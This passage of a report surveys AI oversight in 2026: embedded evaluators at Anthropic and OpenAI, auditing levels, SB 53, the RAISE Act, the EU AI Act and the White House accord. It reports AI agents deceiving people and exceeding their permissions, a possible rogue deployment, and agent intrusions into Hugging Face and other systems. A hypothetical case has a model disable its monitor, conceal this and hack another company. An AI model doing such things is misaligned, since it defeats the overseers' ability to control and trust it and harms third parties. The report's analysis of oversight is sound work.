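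### The reported request to pause

The New York Times reported on 3 December that the NSA had also asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research. According to Faisal's summary (2026, *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*), the agency had made the request weeks earlier and wanted any further work confined to a small team that would coordinate closely with it. VandeHei also reports a request to pause, but says it is unclear whether all the companies agreed. One fear among intelligence officials was that China could steal the work.

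The NSA disputed these accounts on 8 December (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*). The two companies' joint statement does not mention a request or announce a pause. The companies defended the research, arguing that finding weaknesses early gives defenders time to act and that American laboratories are not the only ones doing this work.

VandeHei makes the broader claim that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several of them. He likens this to "a secret regulatory regime" and broadly approves of the government's approach. If he is right, one layer of oversight is stronger than it looks. But nobody outside the government and the companies can tell what standards the officials apply, or whether they treat competitors equally. This is close to the arrangement Kokotajlo fears, although here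 the officials did warn the public.

### Goldwasser's distinction

On 4 December, Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for work on the foundations of cryptography, responded to the week's events with *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026). She supports caution about publishing discoveries, especially when defenders need time to assess a weakness and respond, but opposes slowing down the research that produces them. She also welcomes closer coordination between AI companies, security agencies and cryptographers.

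Goldwasser argues that people trust encryption because experts have spent decades publicly trying to break it. She also doubts that anyone can keep a mathematical discovery inside one country or a few companies, so a pause would not stop an adversary from making the same discovery. The joint statement cites her on this point. She has a commercial interest in the subject because she co-founded a company that sells encryption products, but her reasoning does not depend on that interest.

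The case offers some support for her view, since two companies separately found weaknesses within months of each other. But both have some of the most capable models in the world, so this is weak evidence of how soon a less capable competitor could do the same. A pause might still make sense if the main danger were theft, because it would leave no new results to steal.

Goldwasser's doubt about containment also applies to the secrecy she accepts. If others will eventually find the same flaws, withholding the methods only gives organisations time to replace the vulnerable encryption, which helps only if they do so before an attacker learns how to break it.

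## Trials of outside assessors working inside AI companies

A company may show outsiders information it won't publish if they agree to keep it confidential. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI have all let outside researchers examine unpublished evidence about their AI systems and report to the public. The arrangements differed in what the researchers could see, how long they had access, and who could remove material before publication.

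### METR's review of an Anthropic report

In 2025 Anthropic wrote a report on the risk of sabotage by its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models, meaning that they would act on their own, against their developers' intentions, in ways that contributed to a later catastrophe. The company concluded that the risk was very low and asked METR to check its reasoning. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) lists what the company shared: the complete report, a draft critique by an internal team, sample data from tests of the models' behaviour, and the evidence behind an earlier decision about how capable Opus 4 was. METR also interviewed key employees and asked whether anyone had blown the whistle about the report.

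METR sent Anthropic an "assurance checklist" of assumptions that METR's conclusions would depend on, and asked the company to confirm them. METR published the questions but could not publish Anthropic's answers.

Anthropic also asked METR to comment publicly on the passages it planned to remove, which covered data filtering, training methods, differences between models and unfinished research. METR considered how much Anthropic had removed, whether its reasons were sound, whether the company had fairly weighed its own interests against the public's, and whether the missing material affected any of METR's disagreements. METR found the redactions reasonable and told readers they were small and clearly marked, but it persuaded Anthropic to describe some of the redacted evidence about how much more capable Opus 4 was than an earlier model.

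METR agreed that the risk was very low. Its main objection was that Opus 4 might act on harmful aims "instinctively", without writing out reasoning that a monitor could catch. An earlier draft of the review listed six significant problems and 17 minor ones, while the final version listed three and nine, partly because Anthropic had improved its report. But this was an easy test of the method, because both sides thought the models were too weak to be very dangerous, so Anthropic had little to lose from an honest review.

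### One assessment of four companies

METR's *Frontier Risk Report* examined how companies used AI internally, instead of a single product, over the four weeks from 16 February 2026. The four companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each let METR use the strongest models it had in-house and read their chains of thought (the text in which a model reasons before it answers). The companies also answered a questionnaire about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how fast they were improving. METR first wrote a private report for each company, and the company then decided which unpublished facts METR could reveal in the public report.

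METR examined whether AI agents could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that they plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small one, but could not have made it very hard to shut down. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) adds that agents given hard tasks routinely deceived people or exceeded their permissions to finish the work or appear to finish it. Outside artificial tests, METR knew of no agent that had taken extreme action to gain long-term power. It expected harder-to-stop rogue deployments to become much more plausible within months.

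The companies had no right to approve the public report. They received a draft a week before publication, and METR made minor edits in response. But METR admits that the pilot was not designed to hold companies firmly to account. Until a company approved the release of its information, it could have left without the public finding out. METR mentioned redactions only when it judged them highly relevant to its conclusions. To protect its relationships with the companies, it also dropped some unflattering claims that were neither well supported nor central, and avoided obvious comparisons between them. The public therefore learned roughly how dangerous internal agents were across the industry, but not which company was the least careful.

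A METR researcher who worked on the exercise later said that the questionnaire had limited it. METR had to plan its argument about risk in advance, because every question needed an obvious connection to models pursuing unintended aims. It could ask whether a model was built to think in something other than human language, and all four companies said theirs were not. But it could not ask a company to describe its training process in detail, which might have revealed a danger nobody had thought of. Lawyers and communications staff checked the answers. For months, only a small group within METR could discuss all the evidence, and new considerations came up once METR could talk to more people. The researcher would prefer total research transparency, with no need to justify each question, but sees embedded assessors as a promising second choice.

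### METR staff inside Anthropic

The case for embedding assessors strengthened in 2026, after OpenAI's AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that testing the finished model shortly before release could not have caught this problem, because it arose much earlier in development.

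In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised embedded evaluators "employee-like access" and compared them to the supervisors who work inside banks. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced the first team in October. The company wants evaluators to understand its systems as well as it does and to give the public their reasoned conclusions, because some safety evidence is too dangerous or commercially sensitive to publish.

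Anthropic gave six METR employees company equipment and workspace (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026). They can use internal tools and systems almost as freely as Anthropic's own risk-assessment team, according to the news report *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026). Anthropic can require METR to redact certain sensitive information but cannot veto its conclusions (Boero, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, 2026).

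The older terms had formally been much more restrictive. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on the company's internal report, and Anthropic could have blocked the review or removed any part of it, though it removed nothing. Anthropic cut far more from METR's next assessment, which drew on much greater access.

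In that assessment, METR estimated how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on it from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on test scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3 times. It guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the speed-up.

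METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose that Anthropic had made redactions. The report also includes a table showing which important evidence METR could and could not discuss.

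Even with these cuts, the public learned something that Anthropic's own report had obscured. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of that report. In the public version, from August, Anthropic said that AI had greatly sped up its research but had not doubled its pace. In the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below a factor of two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied a factor of 1.97. In its separate *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

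### Conclusions without the evidence

METR acknowledged that much of the hidden evidence about Anthropic's research speed could be interpreted in several ways. This supports an objection that Cotra (2026) had made in September in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*. Cotra argues that it is too early to talk of "verifying" or "auditing" safety, because nobody has a settled method for measuring whether an AI system would try to escape human control. Companies report scores on tests of good behaviour, but their training may just have taught the models to do well on those tests. Cotra concludes that the evidence should be public, because safety standards cannot develop if everyone has to rely on a private judgement.

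The objection is much stronger for estimates like the speed-up at Anthropic, where another expert might read the same data differently, than for simple factual claims that an assessor can check without much interpretation, such as whether a company marked its redactions. Publishing all the data would have let other experts check the estimate, but it could also have helped Anthropic's competitors. A second assessor with the same access could test METR's interpretation while keeping the data private, although Anthropic would have to trust more people with its secrets.

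### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised "employee-like access" in September 2026. Later that month, OpenAI published its principles for outside assessments, which include time to fix problems before assessors publish them (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce.

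Two of them have described their terms in detail. The table compares these terms with METR's at Anthropic. It draws on Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, and the excerpts from OpenAI and Apollo Research quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
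|---|---|---|---|
| **Length** | Ongoing | Four months | Six weeks, with a fuller assessment planned for 2027 |
| **Subject** | Risks from Anthropic's models and the way it develops them | Whether models try to undermine the people controlling them, and whether anyone would notice | Whether OpenAI's own tests catch deception and similar behaviour |
| **Access** | Internal tools and systems, much like Anthropic's own risk team | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring records | A handful of models, selected tests, past transcripts and safety case documents |
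| **Company's control over publication** | Can redact non-public information, but has no veto | Can request redaction of confidential evidence, but not just because a finding is unfavourable | Can request redaction of non-public information, and bars any results about internal-only models |
| **What the assessor can say about the limits** | That Anthropic made redactions, and whether they affected its findings | How redactions and gaps in access affected its conclusions | Which requests for access OpenAI refused, and whether restrictions affected its conclusions |

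Transluce cannot publish results about internal-only models. This is a serious restriction, because the main reason to work inside a company is to examine what the public cannot see. But Transluce will give its complete findings to the board's Safety and Security Committee, which can delay a release. Apollo Research cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo Research can establish it independently, but it can tell readers if OpenAI refuses to confirm something.

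METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run to date of reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for good results. METR will set its own priorities within the agreed access. Goodfire will study what happens inside the models, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's role resembles contract work, and mentions a news report that OpenAI had considered buying the company for more than $5 billion.

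Transluce itself writes that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, made the same complaint about the whole programme in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Only two of the four assessors seemed free to talk to employees, and none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Von Arx argued that conversations with staff matter because "they tell you what you're missing." OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessment exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Mowshowitz thinks the agreements plausibly satisfy the White House accord's clause on external auditors, but not Altman's promise.

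Giving OpenAI time to fix problems before publication is reasonable for a flaw that attackers could exploit. It is harder to justify for a finding about the company's carelessness, since the delay would protect only its reputation.

### Four levels of assurance

In January 2026, before any of these embedded arrangements, Brundage and colleagues proposed turning such assessments into regular audits. Auditors would use confidential evidence to check a company's claims about safety and security, and compare its practices with its own policies, the law and industry best practice. They argue that publication alone is not enough, because public documents rarely give the exact conditions of a test or reveal whether a company softened or withheld a bad result.

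They define four AI Assurance Levels, which tell readers how much confidence an audit deserves:

- **AAL-1** is the best current practice. Auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can mainly judge one particular system. Brundage and colleagues recommend this as the minimum for frontier AI.
- **AAL-2** requires more unpublished information and less reliance on the company's word, and considers risks across the whole company. This is their near-term goal for the leading developers.
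- **AAL-3** would go further in checking the company's systems, decisions and records independently. It is not yet feasible.
- **AAL-4** would let auditors rule out any significant deception by the company. This is not yet feasible either.

Depending on the level of the audit, auditors might need to interview staff and see a model's internal workings, training processes, compute allocation and records of management decisions. To protect secrets, only a few auditors could read the most sensitive documents, on site and under a strict confidentiality agreement. AI could also summarise material too sensitive for auditors to see, though they would then have to trust the summary.

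METR's work at Anthropic appears closest to AAL-2, because METR combined internal data with interviews and challenged the company's public account. The OpenAI pilots are narrower. None of these trials could rule out that a company was hiding evidence from its assessors.

Audits also go out of date quickly. Brundage and colleagues want each conclusion to lapse when the assumptions behind it no longer hold. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends continuous assessment, with detailed reports at least every three months. Transluce's six-week pilot is too short to follow that schedule, but it may help both sides plan a longer one.

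Several people who co-wrote the auditing proposal work for METR, Apollo Research or Transluce, which would gain work if companies adopted it. But the proposal would also subject such organisations to an accreditation scheme and an "auditor of auditors" that could revoke their accreditation.

### Can a company's guests hold it to account?

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of them. Gyges argues that similar ties would disqualify an accountant from auditing a company. Gyges also rejects the comparison with bank supervision, because Anthropic can withdraw METR's access at any time, while a bank cannot dismiss its government supervisor.

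In May 2026, METR (2026) publicly judged that an Anthropic report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risks of AI automating research. METR also published an updated review to reflect the changes it expected Anthropic to make. In its November assessment, it again disagreed publicly with the company. METR takes no payment from Anthropic for this work, but it accepts free use of the company's models. These cases show that METR will criticise a company that tolerates criticism, but not what would happen if its findings threatened an important product.

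Paid assessors have a more obvious conflict of interest. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reported that Anthropic pays the consulting firm Accenture to embed evaluators, and that Anthropic has said pooled or government funding would be better. Brundage and colleagues also want new ways to pay auditors, standard terms that stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, and waiting periods for people who move between auditors and AI companies. These measures would reduce the pressure to please a client, but only a legal duty to admit assessors would stop a company from ending the arrangement.

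The shortage of qualified people is harder to solve by changing the terms. Anthropic's team has six people, and METR is also assessing OpenAI. If METR overlooks a kind of danger, both companies could be left without an outside check on it. A small team can still be useful. One METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new weaknesses. But a few good investigations don't provide continuous coverage of every frontier developer.

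### Keeping the assessors from leaking

Each assessor is another person who could reveal a secret by accident, sell it or have it stolen. To reduce this risk, METR sorts information into six confidentiality levels, the lowest being public and the highest restricted to a small project team. When a company shares an unreleased model, METR gives it an animal codename, such as "playful-panda", and only the people testing the model can see its answers. New employees practise deflecting awkward questions. METR warns them that even denying access to a model can reveal something, because if they later refuse to comment on another model, people could infer that they have access to it. METR also records slips and near-misses, and has outside experts review its security.

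METR (2026) reported two security incidents. In March, attackers stole a key that let them use public AI models at METR's expense. In May, someone probed METR's systems and tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data through a connection that METR had left exposed by mistake. METR believes that the attackers obtained no sensitive information in either case. The incidents support its decision to restrict access internally, but they also show that attackers target assessors.

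Having assessors work inside the company can reduce this risk, because the evidence can stay on the developer's computers and under its security controls. GovAI counts this as an advantage over sending material to outsiders. An assessor could still remember a training method and pass it on, but the developer already runs that risk with its own employees, who are far more numerous.

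## Laws and pledges that require several layers of checks

An AI company that voluntarily lets assessors in can also end their access. Laws in California, New York and the European Union impose duties that a developer cannot cancel, although these mostly concern what it must tell the government and the public. Six American companies have also made a joint pledge at the White House that commits them to more outside checking than California's law requires, but not to any disclosure.

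| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | EU: AI Act and code of practice | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status in December 2026 | In force since 1 January 2026 | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Duties since August 2025, fines possible since August 2026 | Voluntary pledge of 29 September 2026 |
| Companies covered | Developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. Most duties apply only if yearly revenue exceeds $500 million | Largely the same companies | Suppliers of general-purpose models in the EU, with stricter duties above 10²⁵ operations | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI |
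| What the public gets | Safety framework, report on each new model | Much the same | Summary of training data, and in some cases of safety documents | Nothing |
| What the government gets | Serious incidents within 15 days, summaries of risk from internal use | Serious incidents within 72 hours, a statement identifying the developer | Safety reports, serious incidents, technical documents on request | Nothing |
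| Who checks | Attorney general | New office in the Department of Financial Services, attorney general | The European Commission's AI Office, and outside evaluators under the code | Internal team, external auditor, board committee |
| Protection of secrets | Redactions, confidential incident reports | Redactions | Officials must keep trade secrets confidential | Each company agrees terms with its auditor |
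| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher | None |

### California's SB 53

The law firm Goodwin (2025) describes SB 53 as the first American law on frontier AI safety and a milder successor to the vetoed SB 1047. SB 53 concerns catastrophic risk, meaning a foreseeable chance that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion of damage.

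A large developer must publish a safety framework that explains how it would recognise and reduce such risks and, according to Brookings, how it protects the weights of unreleased models. The Center for AI Safety's *California’s SB-53 Passes the Legislature* adds that the developer must review the framework every year and publish any changes within 30 days.

The developer writes these rules itself, but it must then follow them and must not lie about whether it does. This is close to the remedy Anthropic proposed. But the law still allows a weak framework. For example, the developer must explain how it uses outside assessors, but the law does not require it to hire any.

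More sensitive information goes to California's Office of Emergency Services. Developers send it summaries of the risks from using their models internally, either quarterly or on another reasonable schedule they set. Only staff who need to know may read these summaries. The Legislature also exempted incident reports from the state's public records law.

A developer may redact the documents it publishes to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must say what kind of material it removed and why, as far as it safely can, and keep the full version for five years, so an investigator could later check whether the redactions were honest. The weakness is that the office sees the company's own summary of its risks, but SB 53 gives the office no power to inspect the records behind that summary.

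The law defines four kinds of "critical safety incident" that a developer must report:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, alters them or copies them, and this leads to death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this leads to death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, and in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

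The first definition is narrow. If a spy copied the weights of the best American model, which is Aschenbrenner's main fear, the definition would not require a report to California's emergency office unless someone was hurt as a result.

### New York's RAISE Act

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, called SB 53 a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. New York followed it closely. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after the legislature agreed to amend it, and signed the amendments in March 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes Hochul as complaining that the original imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity".

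In the original bill, the public would have read a redacted safety plan, and the attorney general could have demanded the full one. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* explains that under the amendments, developers will instead report to a new office in the Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers. A large developer must also file a statement identifying itself before it develops, deploys or operates a frontier model in the state, according to the Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act*.

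This may prove the stronger of the two state regimes, because the department can write detailed rules and has long experience of examining reluctant companies. AlgeriaTech's *What the RAISE Act Does* notes that developers will have to keep records for the department to inspect. However, the negotiators cut the maximum fines to a tenth of those in the original bill. A $1 million fine is 0.2% of yearly revenue for the smallest company with the full set of duties, and a far smaller share for the leading ones.

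New York's office may accept federal laws or guidance as an alternative standard for reporting incidents, according to the law firm Davis Polk. California has a similar provision. A developer could then file a single report with the federal government, but the White House accord would not qualify because it doesn't require any reporting.

### The EU's rules for general-purpose models

The EU's AI Act applies to any company that supplies a general-purpose model in Europe, wherever the company is based. CGTN (2026) describes the Act's duties as binding, in contrast to voluntary American arrangements. It says these duties include safety testing and incident reporting for the most powerful models. The Act presumes that a model belongs to this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027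 to comply.

A code of practice published in July 2025 explains how a developer can meet these duties, with chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. A signatory gives the AI Office its safety framework and a report on each of its most powerful models. It must also have independent outsiders evaluate each of these models, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or no qualified evaluator is available. California has no equivalent requirement.

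Signing the code is voluntary, but a company that does not sign must still show the AI Office that it complies with the Act in some other way. In 2025 Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the whole code, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused.

AlgeriaTech compares New York's fines with an EU maximum of 7% of worldwide revenue. The 7% applies to banned uses of AI, and the limit for suppliers of general-purpose models is 3%. Even at 3%, a company with revenue of $30 billion could be fined $900 million in Europe, compared with $1 million per violation in California.

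### What outsiders can see so far

Developers have begun to publish what California's law requires. Anthropic, for example, released its framework in December 2025. Other filings are confidential, so outsiders cannot check whether, or how soon, a developer reported an event like the attack on Hugging Face. From January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish a yearly summary of incidents without the companies' names. In Europe, too, safety reports go to the AI Office, not the public. Neither law has yet led to a well-known fine.

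Only the attorney general can collect SB 53's penalties, but the Hugging Face attack has reached court through a private lawsuit. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* reports that a legal advocacy group and a law firm filed a class action against OpenAI in San Francisco. They rely mainly on California's computer-crime law and argue that OpenAI cannot excuse itself by saying the AI acted on its own. A lawsuit can force a company to hand over internal documents, so it may reveal facts that a confidential report would not.

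Investors also have a legal right to information, because a company that offers shares to the public has to describe its main risks. Anthropic's leaked prospectus warns of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026).

### The White House accord

President Trump published the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI, not a reference to machines far beyond human ability, according to *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). The text is titled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Trump signed it, as did Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Sundar Pichai for Google, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Jensen Huang for the chip designer Nvidia, Greg Brockman for OpenAI and Elon Musk for xAI. Microsoft,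 which had agreed in May to government testing of its models, did not sign.

webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) gives almost the whole text. Each company commits itself to four layers:

1. Internal controls monitor what models can do, and whether they behave as intended, during both training and deployment. The controls cover areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. They must also ensure that models do not hack or enter technical systems "in unintended ways".
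2. An internal team makes sure that the controls, monitoring and detection work, and that someone fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the same things.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from the staff who run the controls and from the internal and external auditors, and ensures that the company fixes what they find.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to update safety standards. The clause about hacking was a response to recent events. Mascellino (2026) notes in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that Anthropic had reported four cases in which its models entered other organisations' systems without permission, and that Meta and OpenAI had disclosed similar incidents that occurred during tests.

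The accord is brief, but its design has two strengths. It applies during training, so a company cannot wait until release to start checking. The external auditor reports to the board committee, which makes it harder for managers to filter bad news before directors hear it.

But all four layers are either part of the company or under contract to it. No government body reviews the results, and the public receives no report. The accord sets no deadlines or penalties. Trump called it "morally binding" and told reporters that outsiders would find it very hard to examine such complex models. He named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA as agencies that could deal with wrongdoing. Duball notes that he did not mention the Federal Trade Commission, which can act against companies that deceive consumers, including by making false promises.

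Avani Desai, who runs the assessment firm Schellman, objects in *Schellman CEO* (Desai, 2026) that the accord does not define who counts as an independent auditor. Desai argues that two developers could both keep the pledge with audits of very different quality. One might hire a firm that had helped to design the controls under review, or agree a scope too narrow to cover the main risks. Desai wants minimum qualifications, disclosure of conflicts of interest and independent review of the auditors' work. Schellman sells such audits and would benefit from these rules, but Brundage and colleagues made a similar case for accrediting auditors before the accord existed.

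Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center rejects the whole approach. Duball reports that he thinks only legal liability, regulation and a change in the dynamics of the race will reduce the risks. His argument gained support on the day of the ceremony, when The New York Times reported that OpenAI had ignored staff warnings about security months before the Hugging Face attack. An internal team is a weak check if executives can overrule it without outsiders finding out.

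The signatories reply that they had to begin somewhere. Zuckerberg and Amodei both called the accord a start, and the signatories acknowledge in its text that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, an article for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) welcomes the accord as a step towards a standard for self-regulation but notes that other questions remain unanswered. David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, seemed to think nothing more was needed, saying that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

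Anthropic and OpenAI let in embedded assessors in the weeks after the ceremony, which fits the idea that the accord was a start. But they had promised to do so before the ceremony, so the accord may not have been the reason. SB 53 offers one way to enforce the accord. If a signatory wrote the four layers into its published framework, the attorney general could penalise it for abandoning them.

### Federal proposals

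On the day of the accord, Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the intelligence committee, tried to pass a bill to create an AI Safety Board. A Republican objected, which was enough to stop it. *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection* (Belmore, 2026) reports that Warner will keep trying. A federal board would add a layer of oversight that the companies did not choose, whatever its exact powers.

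The Senate can pass a bill without a vote if every senator consents, so a single objection does not show what the majority thinks. A Republican proposal had failed in the same way two weeks earlier. The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) reports that John Kennedy of Louisiana sought unanimous consent for an AI Emergency Button Act and did not get it.

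Other senators want the government to test models before deployment. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reports that the Republican Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal were pressing for a vote on their AI bill in September. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which they introduced in September 2025, would make developers submit their most advanced systems to a Department of Energy testing programme before deployment. The department could ask for code, training data and weights, and a developer that deployed a system without complying would be fined at least $1 million a day. The department knows how to guard secrets because it runs the laboratories that design American nuclear weapons, but a second copy of the weights would still give thieves a second target. Testing at the developer's own site would avoid this.

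A broader Senate draft would have imposed a duty of care, a legal obligation to take reasonable precautions against harm. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reports that it would also have let the government block unsafe models and overridden state AI laws. This would add a strong federal check but remove California's and New York's, so a lenient administration could leave the country with less protection than it has now. Keeping the states' incident reports alongside the federal power would reduce that danger.

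The Senate talks had stalled by 29 September, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026). Trump opposed federal legislation of this kind, although a White House policy framework had asked Congress to override state laws. Senators will have to reintroduce any bill that has not passed when the present Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

Incident reporting has received less attention. In 2024 Warner and the Republican Thom Tillis proposed a public database of AI security and safety incidents, but companies would have reported to it voluntarily.

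In the meantime, the federal government relies on a voluntary scheme, created by an executive order in June 2026, under which developers share advanced models with the government. Goryachev lists Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI as participants and says testing takes place up to 30 days before release. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for AI safety, told CGTN that the scheme was a step in the right direction but the government needed the power to block dangerous releases.

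### One incident under each set of rules

Suppose that on Monday 1 February 2027, staff at a large Californian developer discover that an unreleased model, which the company uses to write training code, has disabled part of the system that monitors it. The model hid what it had done, then used a stolen password to enter another company's servers, though nobody was hurt.

Under the accord, the internal team should learn of the problem first and make sure someone fixes it. The board committee should receive a report, and the external auditor may find out at its next assessment. An embedded assessor might notice within days. The accord sets no deadline for any of this and does not ask the developer to tell the company it hacked.

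The developer should notify New York's financial regulator by Thursday 4 February, 72 hours after the discovery. The EU's code allows five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, so the AI Office would expect a first report by 6 February and updates at least every four weeks after that. But the developer could argue that it doesn't have to report to the EU, because the Act mainly covers models that companies supply to others. Whether it must report may depend on how closely the model is related to one it already sells there.

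California's deadline is 16 February, or 2 February if the model posed an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The law, reproduced by Counsel Stack, requires the report to include the date of the incident, a short description, the reasons it qualifies and whether it involved internal use. The state may pass the report to the governor, the legislature, the federal government or other state agencies (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025). This sharing may be the only way federal officials hear of the incident, since they have no reporting rule of their own.

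The public might read about the case in California's yearly summary in early 2028, which would not name any company. They might hear soonest from the hacked company, if it noticed the intrusion and chose to disclose it.

Competitors would learn almost nothing from these reports, which is what Ding recommends. But in Ding's model, the people who receive a confidential warning use it to protect others, and SB 53 does not require the Office of Emergency Services to warn other developers whose models might do the same thing.

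### If the company decides not to report

All these deadlines depend on the developer judging that the event was serious enough. In the example, managers might conclude that the tampering did not show a "materially" greater catastrophic risk, and tell no one. The state would then be most likely to find out from an employee who disagreed.

SB 53 protects employees whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report a specific and substantial danger, or a breach of the law, to the attorney general, a federal authority or a superior. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to the person who used it. An engineer outside the safety team has to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which offers less protection for reporting a danger that involves no breach of the law. The RAISE Act has no comparable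 section. The EU's general whistleblower directive covers breaches of the AI Act. A federal bill that Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in 2025 would protect AI workers whatever their role.

Trade-secret law is less of an obstacle to such reports than employees may fear. In the United States, a trade secret is information that is valuable because others do not know it and that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. Information loses that status when it is published, but not necessarily when it is reported confidentially to a regulator. Since 2016, federal law has protected a person who reveals a trade secret in confidence to an official or a lawyer solely to report a suspected violation of the law.

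Neither that exception nor SB 53 covers an employee who goes to a newspaper. Yet the public learned of the ignored warnings at OpenAI because The New York Times had seen company emails.

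## Tests of technology for verifying AI work without exposing it

If the United States and China agreed to limit AI development, each would need evidence that the other was complying, because neither can force the other to tell the truth. Engineers have begun to design and test equipment that could supply this evidence without revealing model weights or algorithmic secrets.

### What a state would have to prove

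Researchers call the state under inspection the prover and the state that checks it the verifier. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, divide the prover's task into four parts:

- The declared models and their outputs really came from the declared process.
- The declared models, data and code have the properties the agreement requires, such as a passing result on a safety test.
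- The known data centres are doing nothing else.
- There are no hidden data centres, and no large scattered collections of chips, that could be used to break the agreement.

They consider only work that uses thousands of advanced chips for several months, so a university laboratory could carry on unobserved.

The checks focus on chips because a large data centre is much harder to hide than a training method or a dataset. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), written by scientific advisers, describes compute as one of the most promising things to verify, partly because frontier AI requires it.

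### Six layers of checks

Baker and colleagues propose six layers, which they consider largely independent of each other:

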